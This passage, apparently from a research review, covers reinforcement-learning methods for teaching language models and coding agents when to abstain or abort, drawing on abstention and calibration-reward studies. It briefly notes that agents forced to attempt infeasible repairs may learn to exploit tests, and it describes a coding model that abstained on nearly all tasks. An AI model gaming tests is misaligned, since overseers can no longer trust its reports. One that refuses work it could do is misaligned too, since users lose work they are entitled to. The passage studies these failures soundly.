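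Jha and colleagues saw something similar on mathematics problems, though their experiment wasn't designed to test it. Granite trained with reinforcement learning alone never abstained, and its accuracy rose from 46% to 66%. Two other versions were first trained on examples of abstaining, then with reinforcement learning. They declined 39% and 44% of problems and solved 35% and 21%. Even on the problems they answered, they were right less often than the version that answered everything. They may have done worse because they got less practice solving problems, but Jha and colleagues suspect that the examples harmed them, and the abstention rewards also differed.

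The version that never abstained had the opposite problem, because reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. Before training, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of the mathematics problems, so about one in 400 groups of eight answers would contain an abstention. A coding agent that never tries its abort action will likewise learn nothing from the abort reward, even if the developer chose the reward well.

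### Keeping the agent in practice

One remedy is to switch off the abort action in two of every eight training runs, chosen at random, so that the agent has to attempt the task. For a repair with p = 0.25, at least one of the two attempts would succeed 44% of the time and give training a solution to reinforce. The update should exclude the decision to attempt, since the agent didn't make it. These runs also show whether the agent can now solve tasks it used to abort.

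In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025), the model must answer every question and then add "sure" or "unsure", and "unsure" counts as an abstention. During training, the model samples ten answers, and a second model groups those with the same meaning. "Sure" earns a reward if at least five answers agree, and "unsure" earns one if fewer do. Correct answers earn a separate reward. On the kind of questions used in training, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 49% to 59%, while four methods that sorted whole questions into known and unknown left it between 35% and 46%.

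Those methods differed in other ways besides practice, so compulsory answers may explain only part of the gap. Agreement is also an imperfect sign of correctness, because a model can make the same mistake ten times. For repairs, the tests would be a better sign of correctness than agreement among patches.

The developer could also change the abort reward during training. On the evenly spread queue, an abort reward of 0.6 risks the drift because it is above the average solve probability, while 0.3 is below it. Starting at 0.3 and raising the reward as the agent improves would keep it below the average at first and allow more practice. Starting at 0 would be a mistake, because the agent might stop using the abort action before aborting earned any reward. Adding easier tasks to the training mix should have a similar effect to starting at 0.3, since it raises the average. These suggestions follow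 from the theory, and the runs without a reward signal from hard questions support them only indirectly.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* proposes fixing the problem by removing the abort action from training. The model attempts every task and reports its confidence. The developer applies the abort reward only in deployment, by comparing it with the reported confidence. As in RLCR, the training reward combines the Brier score with a reward for correctness, but the paper gives correctness more weight.

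The extra weight on correctness matters most on hard tasks, where it gives the agent a much stronger incentive to improve on repairs it almost never solves. With equal weights, an honest attempt with solve probability p earns p² on average, so an improvement from 0 to 0.01 adds only 0.0001. With twice the weight on correctness, the attempt earns p + p², and the same improvement adds 0.0101.

The experimenters used the doubled weight to train the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same mix that had made it stop answering. The share of questions it answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of questions and reached 94% accuracy. A small probe estimated confidence from the model's activations, so the results don't show that a model can learn to state its confidence equally well in words.

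Mohamadi and colleagues have contrary evidence. They compared their MATH models, which were trained to abstain, with an RLCR model that answered only when its stated confidence reached the threshold. Their models scored 1.5 points more per 100 problems at a penalty of 1, about 4 more at penalties of 2 and 5, and 18.6 more at a penalty of 10.

Poor calibration explains some of the largest gap. Raising the confidence cutoff from 0.83 to 0.91 withheld another 41% of the answers, and about 92% of those were correct. Giving all of these answers would have been worthwhile even at a penalty of 10 and would have closed about a third of the gap. The comparison also weighted correctness and calibration equally, so it didn't test the exact repair. It still shows that training abstention directly can work better when the abort reward is fixed and training doesn't collapse.

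A separate judge is another way to keep the abort reward out of training. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, a second copy of the model learned from 8,000 graded answers to predict whether an answer was correct. Using this judge instead of the original model's recalibrated confidence raised the share of questions answered from 20% to 31% and cut errors among those answers from 23% to 14.5%. Each judge took about 40 minutes to train, and each reinforcement-learning run took two hours. But on a second set of questions, the judge scored slightly below a policy of always abstaining.

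Requiring an agent to attempt every task creates a risk in coding that is absent from these experiments. An agent can't honestly earn the reward for passing the tests when the repair is infeasible, so training may reinforce exploits. A developer who removes the abort action during training therefore needs to screen out infeasible tasks or detect exploits reliably. The developer could also keep a separate action for reporting infeasible tasks.

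All the training results in this section come from question answering, mathematics and logic puzzles. The coding model that Agarwal and colleagues trained, described earlier, abstained on almost every task even though attempting them all should have earned far more reward. The drift doesn't readily explain this collapse, unless the model solved far fewer tasks early in training. If the training divided rewards by the group's standard deviation, the effective threshold would have moved to 0.5 once attempts became rare. That could have kept the model from recovering, but it wouldn't explain why attempts became rare.
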